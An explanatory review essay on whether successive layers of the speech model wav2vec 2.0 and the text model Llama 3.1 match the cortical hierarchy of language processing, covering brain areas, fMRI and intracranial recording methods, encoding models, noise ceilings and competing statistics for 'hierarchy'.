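# Do deep layers of speech and language models mirror the cortical hierarchy of language?

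## The question, the brain areas and the two models

An artificial neural network for speech or text transforms its input in a fixed series of steps called layers. Neuroscientists often describe language processing in the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as a similar series in which early areas respond to sound and later areas respond to words, sentences and stories. This proposed order is called the cortical hierarchy. To compare the two, researchers record people's brain activity as they listen to a story, feed the same story to a network, and test how well each layer's activity predicts the activity of each brain area. If the two orders match, shallow layers (those near the input) should predict early areas best, and deep layers later ones.

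Papers on the subject make claims of three different strengths, and it is easy to slide from one into the next:

- Prediction: some layer of the network predicts activity in some area of the brain.
- Order: deeper layers predict areas further along the cortical hierarchy.
- Computation: the brain and the network perform the same sequence of operations on language.

The prediction claim is easy to satisfy. A loudness meter next to a loudspeaker will predict activity in auditory cortex to some degree, because both rise and fall with the speech, even though the meter does not process language. The order claim requires different layers to predict different areas best, in the right sequence. If one middle layer predicted every area best, the prediction claim would hold and the order claim would fail. The computation claim is stronger still, because two systems can pass through similar stages by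 different means. It could also be true while the order across areas looks weak, if a single area carries out several steps in sequence. The match would then appear in the timing of brain activity rather than its location.

Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, write that the functional hierarchy of the speech model wav2vec 2.0 "aligns with the cortical hierarchy of speech processing". A review, *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), reports a similar order over time, with shallow layers matching early brain responses and deep layers matching later ones, but treats its robustness and mechanistic meaning as open questions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, are more sceptical. They argue that a good prediction shows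 that a model contains information relevant to brain activity but does not explain why. Their text models predicted activity across much of the brain in listeners to Mandarin, English and French, with little sign that layer depth followed the cortical hierarchy.

*Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) defines a "representation" as information that a linear model can read from, or predict in, a pattern of activity. This definition is useful but weak, because it implies that the loudness meter and the auditory cortex share a representation.

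### Where the areas lie

A gyrus is a ridge of cortex and a sulcus is a groove between ridges. Most of the language areas lie around the edges of the Sylvian fissure, a deep groove that runs backwards along the side of the brain from behind the temple, passing above the ear. The temporal lobe lies below the fissure, and the frontal and parietal lobes lie above it (Obersnel, Probst and colleagues, *Computational Neuroanatomy of Language*, 2026).

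Sound arrives at Heschl's gyrus, a small ridge that contains the primary auditory cortex. It runs crosswise on the upper face of the temporal lobe, hidden inside the Sylvian fissure. The superior temporal gyrus (STG) is the long ridge just below the fissure, and Heschl's gyrus is technically part of its upper surface. The superior temporal sulcus (STS) runs under the STG, parallel to the fissure. The anterior temporal lobe (ATL) is at the front of the temporal lobe and ends in the temporal pole. The inferior parietal lobule (IPL) is behind and above the temporal lobe. It consists of two curved ridges, the supramarginal gyrus, which wraps around the end of the Sylvian fissure, and the angular gyrus, which wraps around the end of the STS. The inferior frontal gyrus (IFG) is across the fissure from the temporal lobe, low in the frontal lobe. Obersnel and colleagues label the rearmost of its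 three parts Broca's area, though many authors include the middle part as well.

Both hemispheres have all these areas. The posterior temporal areas are involved in language on both sides, while some of the anterior temporal, parietal and frontal areas are more involved in the dominant hemisphere, usually the left.

In its simplest version, the cortical hierarchy runs from Heschl's gyrus through the superior temporal gyrus (STG) and sulcus (STS) to the anterior temporal lobe (ATL), inferior parietal lobule (IPL) and inferior frontal gyrus (IFG). Obersnel and colleagues instead use a dual-stream model, in which one route links sound to articulation and a partly parallel route links sound to meaning.

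Studies can also use the same name for different pieces of cortex. Evanson and colleagues include Heschl's gyrus in the STG, use only the temporal pole for the ATL, and define a frontal region that extends well beyond the IFG. Millet and colleagues separate Heschl's gyrus from the STG. Averaging over an STG that includes Heschl's gyrus mixes the first stage of the hierarchy with the next, which can hide a change in which layer predicts best.

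### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain, in small blocks called voxels. These changes follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. The recordings that Yang and colleagues used have voxels about 3.8 mm wide and one scan every two seconds. The French audiobook in the study by Evanson and colleagues has 14,353 words in 90 minutes, and at that pace a single scan spans about five words. So fMRI is good for locating the activity that a layer predicts but poor for timing it.

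Intracranial electrodes record voltage directly from brain tissue with millisecond precision, and a standard contact picks up activity from about 3 to 5 mm of cortex (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*). Surgeons implant the electrodes in people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. They choose the locations based on clinical need, so coverage is patchy and differs from patient to patient.

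The two main types are electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses strips or grids on the surface of the cortex, and stereotactic EEG (sEEG), which uses thin probes that go into it. ECoG is largely confined to the exposed ridges, as *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* explains, whereas sEEG reaches into the grooves, with contacts 2 mm long and 3.5 mm apart. This is an advantage for studying language, because the STS is a groove and Heschl's gyrus is hidden in one. Evanson and colleagues used sEEG and reduced the signal to 20 samples a second, which is much coarser than the electrodes allow but still 40 times finer than one scan every two seconds.

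Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure the magnetic fields that electrical currents in the cortex produce. It needs no surgery and has millisecond precision. It is weak at locating activity, because different patterns of activity inside the brain can produce the same pattern at the sensors. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* puts the spatial resolution of MEG and scalp EEG at millimetres to centimetres.

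### What a layer does

Each layer of a network produces a list of vectors, one for each piece of the input. Researchers compare these vectors, called the layer's activations, with the brain recordings. Wav2vec 2.0 and the text model Llama 3.1 both consist mostly of transformer layers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017.

A transformer layer takes the vectors from the layer below and updates each of them in two steps. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some normalisation, and treating attention as a single operation where real models run several in parallel, the update is

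$$a_i = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,V h_j^{(l)}$$

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = a_i + F(a_i)$$

The sum in the upper line is attention, which brings information from other positions $j$ to position $i$ after a trained matrix $V$ has transformed it. The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive, add up to one, and depend on the vectors, so the vector for a noun can contribute heavily to the vector for a pronoun that refers to it. In the lower line, $F$ is a small trained network applied to each position separately.

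Both steps add to the existing vector without erasing its contents, so information from layer 3 can survive to layer 26, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar. This makes the order claim harder to test, since a deep layer may predict an early area simply because it still carries information from a shallow layer. However, Voita and colleagues found that in models that process text from left to right, information about the current piece of text fades with depth while information about the next piece builds up. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) takes this finding as its starting point.

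Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often give a layer's depth as a fraction of the total. In a 32-layer model, a depth of 0.1 is about layer 3 and a depth of 0.8 is about layer 26.

### Wav2vec 2.0 starts from sound

Wav2vec 2.0 takes in the raw waveform, 16,000 numbers per second of audio. In the design that Baevski, Zhou and colleagues published in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), seven convolutional blocks slide small filters along the signal and produce one vector every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. (Evanson and colleagues count six blocks.) The base version then passes these vectors through 12 transformer layers, in which every position can draw on the sound before and after it. At the pace of the French audiobook, a word takes up about 19 vectors on average, including pauses, and the input doesn't mark where words begin or end.

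Training uses no text. The procedure hides about 49% of the vectors before they enter the transformer, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. A separate module meanwhile turns the original, unhidden vectors into units from a limited stock. For each hidden step $t$, training pushes the transformer's output $c_t$ towards the unit $q_t$ that belongs there and away from 100 decoys, by minimising

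$$L_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, $\kappa$ is a constant (0.1), and the sum runs over the true unit and the decoys. A second term in the loss pushes the model to use all the available units. The decoys come from other hidden steps of the same utterance, so knowing who is speaking helps little in picking out the true unit. Information about which speech sound fits the gap presumably helps a lot.

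It is unclear how much speech the model in the 2025 study was trained on. Evanson and colleagues report 53,000 hours, but they name the base model in their methods, and Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec 2.0* page lists 960 hours for that version and 53,000 only for a larger one. The 960 hours are English audiobooks, so if the methods section is right, the model was not trained on any French, the language of the story the patients heard. At the study's own conversion rate of 150 tokens a minute, 960 hours is fewer than nine million tokens.

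### Llama 3.1 starts from pieces of words

Llama 3.1 8B is a text model that Meta released in July 2024. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000. In English, a token averages about four characters. A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers. These vectors make up layer 0, where a token has the same vector whatever text surrounds it. The vectors then pass through 32 transformer layers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

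The model uses the output of its last layer to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training minimises $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Evanson and colleagues put the training text at 15.6 trillion tokens, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives that number for the largest model in the family, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives "15T+" for the 8-billion-parameter model used in the study. With either figure, Llama's training text was more than a million times larger than wav2vec 2.0's training speech, if the latter was 960 hours. Meta lists French among the supported languages.

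The difference in input probably matters more than the difference in quantity. Wav2vec 2.0 receives sound, and anything word-like in its activations has to develop over its layers. Llama 3.1 receives written pieces of words, without voice, melody or timing. A depth of 0.1 is therefore close to the acoustics in wav2vec 2.0 but already at the level of words in Llama 3.1. No layer of Llama 3.1 processes sound as Heschl's gyrus does, so its layers could follow only the later part of the cortical hierarchy, from words to sentences and stories. A depth effect is still possible within that part.

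Evanson and colleagues analyzed brain recordings from 46 people aged 2 to 46. Adding a deep layer of wav2vec 2.0 (depth 0.8) to a shallow one (depth 0.1) raised the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 0.0113 on average, with the largest gains in language areas such as the STG and STS. The same comparison for Llama 3.1 showed no gain (a change of -0.001, p = 0.929).

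## How far the cortex itself orders speech and language

The layers of a network can mirror a cortical hierarchy only if the cortex has one, and whether it does depends on the kind of order. In a spatial order, areas further from primary auditory cortex carry more abstract information, such as meaning rather than pitch. In an order in time, activity related to a word's sound precedes activity related to its meaning, all within a fraction of a second. In an order of timescale, some areas respond to the sound of the moment, while others combine information over seconds or minutes of speech.

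The cortex could have one of these orders without the others. For example, two areas could start responding at the same moment, one to syllables and the other to the plot of the story.

A network computes its layers in order, but that order has no fixed relation to milliseconds or to timescale. Llama 3.1 can draw on every earlier token from its first transformer layer onwards, so its design doesn't reserve long stretches of text for the deep layers. A network could therefore match the cortex in one kind of order but not in another.

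### From sound to meaning across the temporal lobe

Much of the recent work starts from Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel's 2007 version of the dual-stream model. In their account, the superior temporal gyrus (STG) analyses the sound in both hemispheres, and the superior temporal sulcus (STS) handles phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. Processing then splits into two streams. The ventral stream runs through the middle and lower temporal lobe and links speech sounds to meaning. The dorsal stream, mostly in the left hemisphere, runs through the boundary between the temporal and parietal lobes to the frontal lobe, linking speech sounds to the movements that produce them.

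This gives a single order only until the pathways split. Motor speech areas and the anterior temporal lobe (ATL) are both far from Heschl's gyrus, but along different pathways, so there is no obvious reason to rank one above the other.

*Hierarchical Organization of Auditory and Motor Representations in Speech Perception* (Evans and Davis, 2015) reports an fMRI experiment that shows what the top of the motor route might look like. Participants heard syllables from different speakers, some of them heavily distorted. Activity patterns in primary auditory cortex reflected how a syllable sounded but not which syllable it was. Patterns in somatomotor cortex, which controls and senses movement, reflected which syllable it was but not how it sounded. The somatomotor patterns are more abstract because they don't depend on the speaker's voice, but they are no closer to representing meaning.

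*The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing* (de Heer, Huth and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of spatial order in the cortex. Seven people listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers described the stories with 80 spectral features (the strength of the sound in each frequency band), 22 articulatory features (how a speaker forms each phoneme, for example with both lips) and 985 semantic features (how often each word occurs near each of 985 common words in a large collection of text). For every voxel, they fitted encoding models (linear regressions that predict brain activity from features of the stimulus) on ten stories and tested them on an eleventh.

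All these features rise and fall together in natural speech, so a voxel that follows one set will also correlate with the others. To separate them, de Heer and colleagues worked out how much each set explained that the other two could not. For the semantic features this is

$$U_{\text{sem}} = R^2_{\text{spec+art+sem}} - R^2_{\text{spec+art}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of a voxel's variance that a model explains. Evanson and colleagues follow much the same logic when they add a deep layer to a shallow one.

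Before this separation, the average correlations between predicted and measured activity in the left hemisphere, corrected for noise, were as follows:

| Area | Spectral | Articulatory | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 0.244 | 0.268 | 0.260 |
| Premotor speech area | 0.056 | 0.220 | 0.276 |
| Broca's area | 0.108 | 0.164 | 0.259 |
| Rest of cortex | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.228 |

Across auditory cortex as a whole, the spectral, articulatory and semantic features do about equally well, and the order appears only at a finer scale. Spectral features explained the most unique variance 10 to 30 mm inward from the crown of the STG, around Heschl's gyrus. Articulatory features explained the most at the crown, and semantic features explained the most 5 to 40 mm outward from it, in and around the STS. The centres of the three regions followed this order in both hemispheres of all seven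 people.

That is good evidence for a spatial order, but it covers only a strip of cortex about 7 cm long, measured along the folds. Beyond the strip, semantic features predicted best almost everywhere, so the study gives no grounds for ranking the inferior parietal lobule (IPL) above the ATL, or the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG) above either. Such a ranking would also have been hard to detect, because the study had no separate features for phrases, sentences or plot.

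The evidence for the middle, articulatory stage is weaker than the evidence for the spectral and semantic stages. The spectral or semantic features also explained most of what the articulatory features explained. We would expect this overlap from an intermediate stage, but de Heer and colleagues point out that it could also come from correlations within speech itself or from the slowness of fMRI.

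They were also surprised by how well semantic features predicted activity inside auditory cortex. Feedback from later areas could be responsible, or a feature that correlates with meaning, such as intonation. A general rise in attention at emotional moments seems an unlikely cause, since different voxels responded to different kinds of words. Feedback would complicate any comparison with wav2vec 2.0 or Llama 3.1, where deep layers never send anything back to shallow ones. The review *Linguistics and Human Brain* describes language processing as hierarchical, parallel and recurrent, with two-way connections between areas.

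### Areas that need longer stretches of speech

A temporal receptive window is the length of time over which past input can affect an area's current response. The idea came from research on vision. In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), viewers watched silent films played forward, backward or in scrambled pieces. Early visual areas responded equally reliably regardless of the order.

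In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) did the same with a seven-minute spoken story. They cut the recording into 608 words (averaging 0.7 seconds), 69 sentences (7.7 seconds) or 11 paragraphs (38 seconds), and shuffled the pieces. They also played the story intact and backward. Eleven people heard each version in an fMRI scanner.

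The measure was the agreement between listeners. If $r_k(t)$ is the activity of a voxel in listener $k$ and $\bar r_{-k}(t)$ is the average activity at the same place in the other listeners, then the reliability of the response is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{corr}\big(r_k,\ \bar r_{-k}\big)$$

All listeners in a condition heard the pieces in the same shuffled order. An area that responds only to the sound at each moment should therefore respond similarly in all of them, even when the speech makes no sense. But if an area combines words into sentences, its activity should differ between listeners when the words come in random order, because there is no consistent structure for it to process.

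Early auditory cortex responded reliably to every version, including the backward one. Further back along the temporal lobe, Lerner and colleagues found an area that responded reliably only when at least the words were intact, then one that required intact sentences. The temporo-parietal junction responded reliably only to intact paragraphs or the whole story, and medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe, only to the whole story.

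Scrambling made activity in some areas less reliable but no weaker. The fluctuations were indistinguishable in size across all five versions in every area the researchers examined.

Lerner and colleagues found further support for this interpretation by putting the brain responses to the shuffled sentences back in the story's original order. In the area with a sentence-length window, the reordered responses resembled those to the intact story, as expected if the area responds to each sentence in much the same way regardless of what came before it. At the temporo-parietal junction, reordered responses resembled those to the intact story when paragraphs had been shuffled, but not when sentences had. They left out the 46% of sentences shorter than six seconds because the blood signal changes too slowly to separate the response to one from the response to the next.

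This order is one of timescale and is also laid out in space, but it isn't a map of linguistic units. Lerner and colleagues say they didn't design the study to find separate areas for words and sentences, and the transitions they saw were gradual. They also expect the windows to depend more on the amount of information than on their length in seconds, since a sentence at a third of its normal speed is still easy to follow.

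### Routes that start at the same time

In a strict serial hierarchy, primary auditory cortex responds first and passes its results to the superior temporal gyrus (STG). Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex*, recording from 636 electrode sites in nine patients who listened to sentences and pure tones. Surgeons had placed electrode grids on the STG and on cortex inside the Sylvian fissure, which surface recordings normally miss.

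Part of the posterior STG responds strongly when a sentence begins and very little afterwards. Its latencies did not differ significantly from those of the primary area on Heschl's gyrus, and activity in the two places correlated best with no delay between them. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the posterior STG may have its own input. But it wasn't a second primary auditory cortex, because its responses to tones were weak and usually had several preferred frequencies, whereas sites on Heschl's gyrus tended to have one.

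Latencies cannot prove that one area does not depend on another, so the researchers also examined the effects of stimulating or removing an area. Electrically stimulating primary auditory cortex made patients hear sounds that weren't there but did not disturb their perception of speech. Stimulating the superior temporal gyrus (STG) did disturb speech perception. A patient whose primary auditory cortex had been surgically removed could still perceive speech.

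The case against a serial order is fairly strong, but it has limits. Only 15 electrodes showed the fast onset response, the evidence from the removal comes from a single patient, and a non-significant difference in latency is weaker evidence than showing that the latencies are equal. The spatial order also still holds. Hamilton and colleagues found that responses to tones became weaker and responses to speech stronger from Heschl's gyrus outward to the STG, which fits de Heer and colleagues' fMRI map. But that map does not imply a relay in which each area waits for the one before it.

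Window length and response time can increase in opposite directions along the temporal lobe. In the regions that Lerner and colleagues sampled, windows are longer towards the back. Hamilton and colleagues recorded later responses towards the front. The two studies covered different stretches of cortex, so their results do not contradict each other, but a single ranking of areas from early to late would misdescribe at least one of them.

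### One language network, or a mosaic

A different objection concerns the upper part of the hierarchy. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev treat the frontal and temporal language areas as one network, separate from the areas that perceive and produce speech sounds and from those that handle reasoning and general knowledge. They see little division of labour within this network, since its temporal and frontal parts all respond to both word meanings and sentence structure.

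This seems to clash with the timescale map, in which the IFG is among the areas with long windows. The method may explain part of the clash. Lerner and colleagues compared listeners at matching coordinates, but language areas are in slightly different places in different people, especially in the frontal lobe. Poor overlap lowers every correlation in an area, and the conditions with the weakest shared response drop below the threshold first. An area with a short window could then look like one that needs whole paragraphs. Fedorenko's group avoids this problem by locating the language areas separately in each person.

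The two views are also largely compatible. The ends of the timescale order, early auditory cortex and medial prefrontal cortex, are both outside the language network. The network could be a single long step between them.

Intracranial recordings suggest that the step contains a mixture of timescales. Regev and colleagues (2024) recorded from 22 patients and found three kinds of response in the language network, with windows of about one, four and six words. Sites of all three kinds were next to one another in both temporal and frontal areas, so the timescales aren't ordered by anatomical position.

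Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the cortex on a much finer scale in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*. They used recordings from two patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who attempted to say some 20,000 sentences. The recordings came from eight arrays in the motor cortex and IFG, each 3.2 mm wide with 64 microelectrodes. The study tested whether the levels of language are segregated, with phonemes in motor cortex and words in the IFG, or form a mosaic, with phonemes, syllables and words all represented in the same small patches.

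The results favour the mosaic. For each array, the researchers listed the ten electrodes that best encoded phonemes, the ten best for syllables and the ten best for words. On average, 9.3 electrodes appeared on all three lists, compared with about 0.2 if each list were picked at random from 64 electrodes. Arrays that were best for decoding phonemes also tended to be best for decoding words. The IFG did not show the expected specialisation in words. Word information there rose only weakly around the moment of speaking, by 29% and 66% in the two arrays, compared with more than 125% in motor cortex.

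The overlap is striking, but it could arise because some microelectrodes pick up a cleaner signal than others. A clean electrode would rank near the top for anything the patch encodes. The overlap would still count against strict segregation, but it would be weak evidence that individual neurons mix the levels. The patients were also speaking rather than listening, and no array was in the temporal lobe, where the evidence for a spatial order is strongest.

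Inside the patches, Gadonneix and colleagues did find differences in timing. Information about a word appeared earlier than information about a phoneme and lasted about a second longer, as expected if a person plans a word before pronouncing it. At any moment, the same few neurons carried information about several successive phonemes or words, and the code kept these separate by changing over time. In their review, *Speech Neurophysiology in Realistic Contexts*, Di Liberto and Ip (2025) describe something similar in listening, where the brain processes speech units of different lengths simultaneously.

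Recent work links Wernicke's area, the part of the posterior temporal lobe that textbooks associate with understanding speech, to producing speech as well. Silva, Leonard and colleagues (2026), in *A neural code for generative speech production in human Wernicke's area*, found a small zone in the left posterior STG that becomes active before a person speaks and is necessary for speaking. It encodes features of whole upcoming words rather than their sounds or the movements needed to say them. According to National Geographic's *A New Clue to Where Speech Originates in the Brain* (2026), the activity starts about a quarter of a second before the word, and the zone varies between people from the size of a bean to the size of a nickel.

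This is compatible with the order that de Heer and colleagues found in listeners, because an area can have one role in listening and another in speaking. But the posterior STG contains one zone that responds to the onset of sound as early as primary auditory cortex does and another that plans whole words. An average over the STG mixes the two zones in proportions that differ from person to person.

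### What each picture predicts for the layers

If the cortex were a simple hierarchy, the layer that best predicts each area would get steadily deeper from Heschl's gyrus to the IFG, and response times would increase in the same order. For Llama 3.1, this pattern would apply only to the higher areas.

If the cortex processes speech in two streams, the best-matching layer would get deeper along each stream separately. Premotor cortex, in the dorsal stream, is far from Heschl's gyrus but might still match a middle layer of wav2vec 2.0 that carries information about phonemes. A single correlation between best-matching layer and distance from auditory cortex could therefore be weak even if the layers got consistently deeper along both streams.

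Parallel inputs to auditory cortex would change very little about which model layer best matches each area. Heschl's gyrus could still match a shallow layer and the STG a deeper one. But a deeper best-matching layer would no longer imply a later response, so a study comparing layers with areas and one comparing layers with response times could reach different answers and both be right.

If the language areas form one network, the best-matching layer of a speech model should get deeper from auditory cortex to the network, then stay about the same from the temporal to the frontal lobe. A text model's input is already words, so its best-matching layers would show little order within the network. They might show some order further on, in areas such as medial prefrontal cortex that process whole stories.

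Of these pictures, the plateau comes closest to the result of Evanson and colleagues, who found a gain from a deep layer of wav2vec 2.0 but none from a deep layer of Llama 3.1. But if some sites combine about six words, a layer that has had more chances to combine words should predict their activity a little better, even if areas don't differ. The lack of a gain is therefore slightly surprising on this view too, unless the shallow layer of Llama 3.1 already contains enough context after about three rounds of attention.

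A mosaic makes the idea of a best layer doubtful. Shallow and deep layers would both predict every patch, a deep layer would improve the prediction by about the same amount everywhere, and small differences in noise could determine which layer predicted best. Any order would have to appear in the timing, with shallow and deep layers predicting the same patch best at different moments. It would be hard to distinguish a mosaic from a patchwork of separate specialised sites using ordinary recordings, because a standard intracranial contact picks up activity from a patch about as wide as one of the arrays that Gadonneix and colleagues used.

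## How a network layer is matched to a brain area

Each of these accounts of the cortex predicts a different pattern of matches between layers and areas. To test the predictions, researchers have to compute a single score from a layer's activations and a brain recording. Most fit an encoding model, the type of regression that de Heer and colleagues used. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, treat each set of features as a hypothesis about what a piece of cortex represents, and test it on new data. Here the features are a layer's activations, and researchers fit a separate regression for each voxel or electrode.

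### From the story to a brain score

To feed the story to a speech model, researchers cut the recording into windows, which are 10 seconds long in Millet and colleagues' study. Within a window, wav2vec 2.0 can draw on later sound, so the vector for one moment may contain information about speech the listener hasn't heard yet. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth avoid this with similar speech models in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023). They slide a 16-second window forward in 100-millisecond steps and keep only the vector at the end of each window. For text models, researchers enter the transcript and match each word's vector to the time the listener heard it.

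Evanson and colleagues next use principal component analysis to reduce the vectors, which have 4,096 numbers each in Llama 3.1, to 50 numbers. The analysis keeps only each vector's position along the 50 directions in which the activations vary most over the story. This makes the regression manageable and layers of different sizes easier to compare. But the analysis doesn't use the brain data, so it discards a direction in which the activations vary little even if that direction predicts brain activity well. The 50 components may also preserve more of one layer than of another.

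The features then have to line up with the recording in time. For fMRI, Millet and colleagues delay and smooth the features with the haemodynamic response function, a standard curve for how blood oxygen rises and falls after a burst of neural activity. Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead give the regression copies of the features delayed by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression weights each copy separately, so the response can have a different shape in each voxel.

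Several words also fall within one scan, and researchers can combine their vectors in different ways. Using *LITcoder*, a software library for building encoding models, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) found that averaging or summing the vectors of all the words in a scan predicts better than keeping only the last. Of four well-known studies they compared, one used no delayed copies and the others used four, six and eight. Brain scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly.

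Electrode recordings need no haemodynamic curve, but the brain still takes time to respond, so Evanson and colleagues use 24 lags, from 0.2 seconds before a feature occurs to 1 second after it. With the features reduced to 50 components, each electrode has 1,200 weights. Without that reduction, Llama 3.1 would need 98,304 weights per electrode, while the average patient's 40 minutes of listening provide only about 48,000 samples.

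Let $X_t$ be the features at time $t$, including the delayed copies, and $Y_t$ the activity of one voxel or electrode. (Evanson and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) Ridge regression finds the weights

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{train}} (Y_t - W X_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises prediction errors, and the last term penalises large weights. Without that term, two features that rise and fall together could receive huge weights of opposite sign that fit only noise. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by trying several values on part of the training data. Evanson and colleagues try ten values, from 0.01 to 10 million.

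The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and the measured activity on data that played no part in the fitting:

$$R = \mathrm{corr}(\hat W X_{\text{test}},\ Y_{\text{test}})$$

A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test data should be a separate stretch of the story, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Evanson and colleagues divide each chapter into ten parts, test on each part in turn and average the ten scores.

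A decoding model reverses the regression and predicts the features from brain activity. Evanson and colleagues fit a separate one for each moment from 2.5 seconds before a word's onset to 3.5 seconds after it, using three successive samples of activity. These models pool the electrodes in an area or across the whole brain, which is good for following a match over time, whereas their encoding models treat each electrode separately to locate the match.

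Decoding scores are harder to compare across layers than encoding scores. An encoding model predicts the same brain activity from every layer, whereas a decoding model has a different target for each layer. Some layers may be easier to predict than others, for example because their main components follow word length, so it is safer to compare the timing of two decoding curves than their height.

### How much text the model receives

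Context length, the amount of preceding text that a model receives with each word, matters most for the deep layers. These layers can differ from layer 0 by combining words, which is impossible if the model receives each word alone.

As context, Yang and colleagues use the current sentence, which averages about 15 words. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, use 50 words in most of their analyses. When they varied the context length for a smaller model related to Llama 3.1, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of its match with the brain rose from 0.19 with one word to 0.93 with 1,000 words, increasing much more slowly after about 50. Evanson and colleagues do not give the context length they used for Llama 3.1, which matters because a short context could by itself make a deep layer look no better than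 a shallow one.

Long contexts can raise scores for reasons unrelated to language. Antonello and colleagues let the context grow to 512 tokens before cutting it back. Near the start of a story the context is still short, and the activations carry information about its length. In some voxels, the fMRI signal also drifts during the first minute or so of a scan. A regression can use context length to predict this drift, which raised scores by up to 20%.

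This artefact was strongest in early auditory cortex, and it most affected speech models and the early layers of text models. It could therefore produce part of the expected hierarchy on its own, by making shallow layers appear to match early areas. Antonello and colleagues remove it by excluding the first 100 seconds of each test story from the score.

### The highest score a model could reach

Brain scores are often below 0.1, but part of every recording is unrelated to the story, so no model of the story could predict it. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score that a perfect model would reach.

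One way to estimate it is to play the same passage several times, since only the part of the response that repeats is predictable. Antonello and colleagues average $N$ repetitions and compute

$$R_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{noise}}}{P_{\text{signal}}}}}$$

where the two $P$ terms are the variance of the noise and of the repeatable signal. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is about 0.32 for a single hearing and 0.73 for the average of ten. The same model would then score more than twice as high on the averaged data.

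Millet and colleagues estimate the ceiling from other listeners instead of repetitions, by predicting one person's activity from the average of everyone else who heard the same story. Their ceiling is 0.287 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.149 in the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG). A brain score of 0.03 would therefore be about a tenth of what is predictable in Heschl's gyrus and a fifth in the IFG.

Neither estimate of the ceiling is a strict limit. The average of other listeners misses responses particular to one person, and it is less accurate where an area's position varies between people. When the ceiling is estimated from repetitions, a model's score can exceed it by chance, especially in noisy voxels, so Antonello and colleagues treat any ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25 when they divide model scores by it.

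Dividing scores by the ceiling can change which area seems best predicted, but not which layer is best within an area, because every layer's score in that area is divided by the same number. Evanson and colleagues report raw correlations, so we can't say what share of the predictable activity their gain for wav2vec 2.0 represents.

### Five statistics that go by the name of hierarchy

Once every layer has a score in every area, researchers can look for an order in several ways. Yang and colleagues point out that studies of "hierarchy" have measured related but different things, which helps explain why they disagree. In the table, $R(s)$ is the score of a shallow layer, $R(d)$ is the score of a deep layer, and $R(s+d)$ is the score of a joint model that uses both layers.

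| Statistic | How to compute it | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | The layer with the highest $R$ in each area | Different areas match different layers |
| Layer gain | $R(s+d) - R(s)$ | The deep layer has relevant information that the shallow one lacks |
| Unique variance | $R^2(s+d) - R^2(s)$ | The same, as a share of the variance in brain activity |
| Pairwise layer difference | The difference in $R$ between every two layers, tested across participants | At least some layers predict an area differently |
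| Lag-layer correlation | The correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match | Deeper layers match later activity |

The best layer is the easiest of these to show on a brain map, and probably the easiest to misread. The following invented scores are for a four-layer network and two brain areas, the superior temporal gyrus (STG) and the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG).

| Layer | STG | IFG |
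|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.052 |
| 1 and 4 together | 0.102 | 0.051 |

A map of best layers shows which layer scores highest in each area, but not by how much. Here the best layer is 1 in the STG and 4 in the IFG, so the map would show a clean gradient from the shallowest layer to the deepest, as a simple hierarchy predicts. But adding layer 4 to layer 1 raises the score by only 0.001 in the IFG and not at all in the STG. The map would look the same if the scores in the IFG had risen from 0.050 to 0.100.

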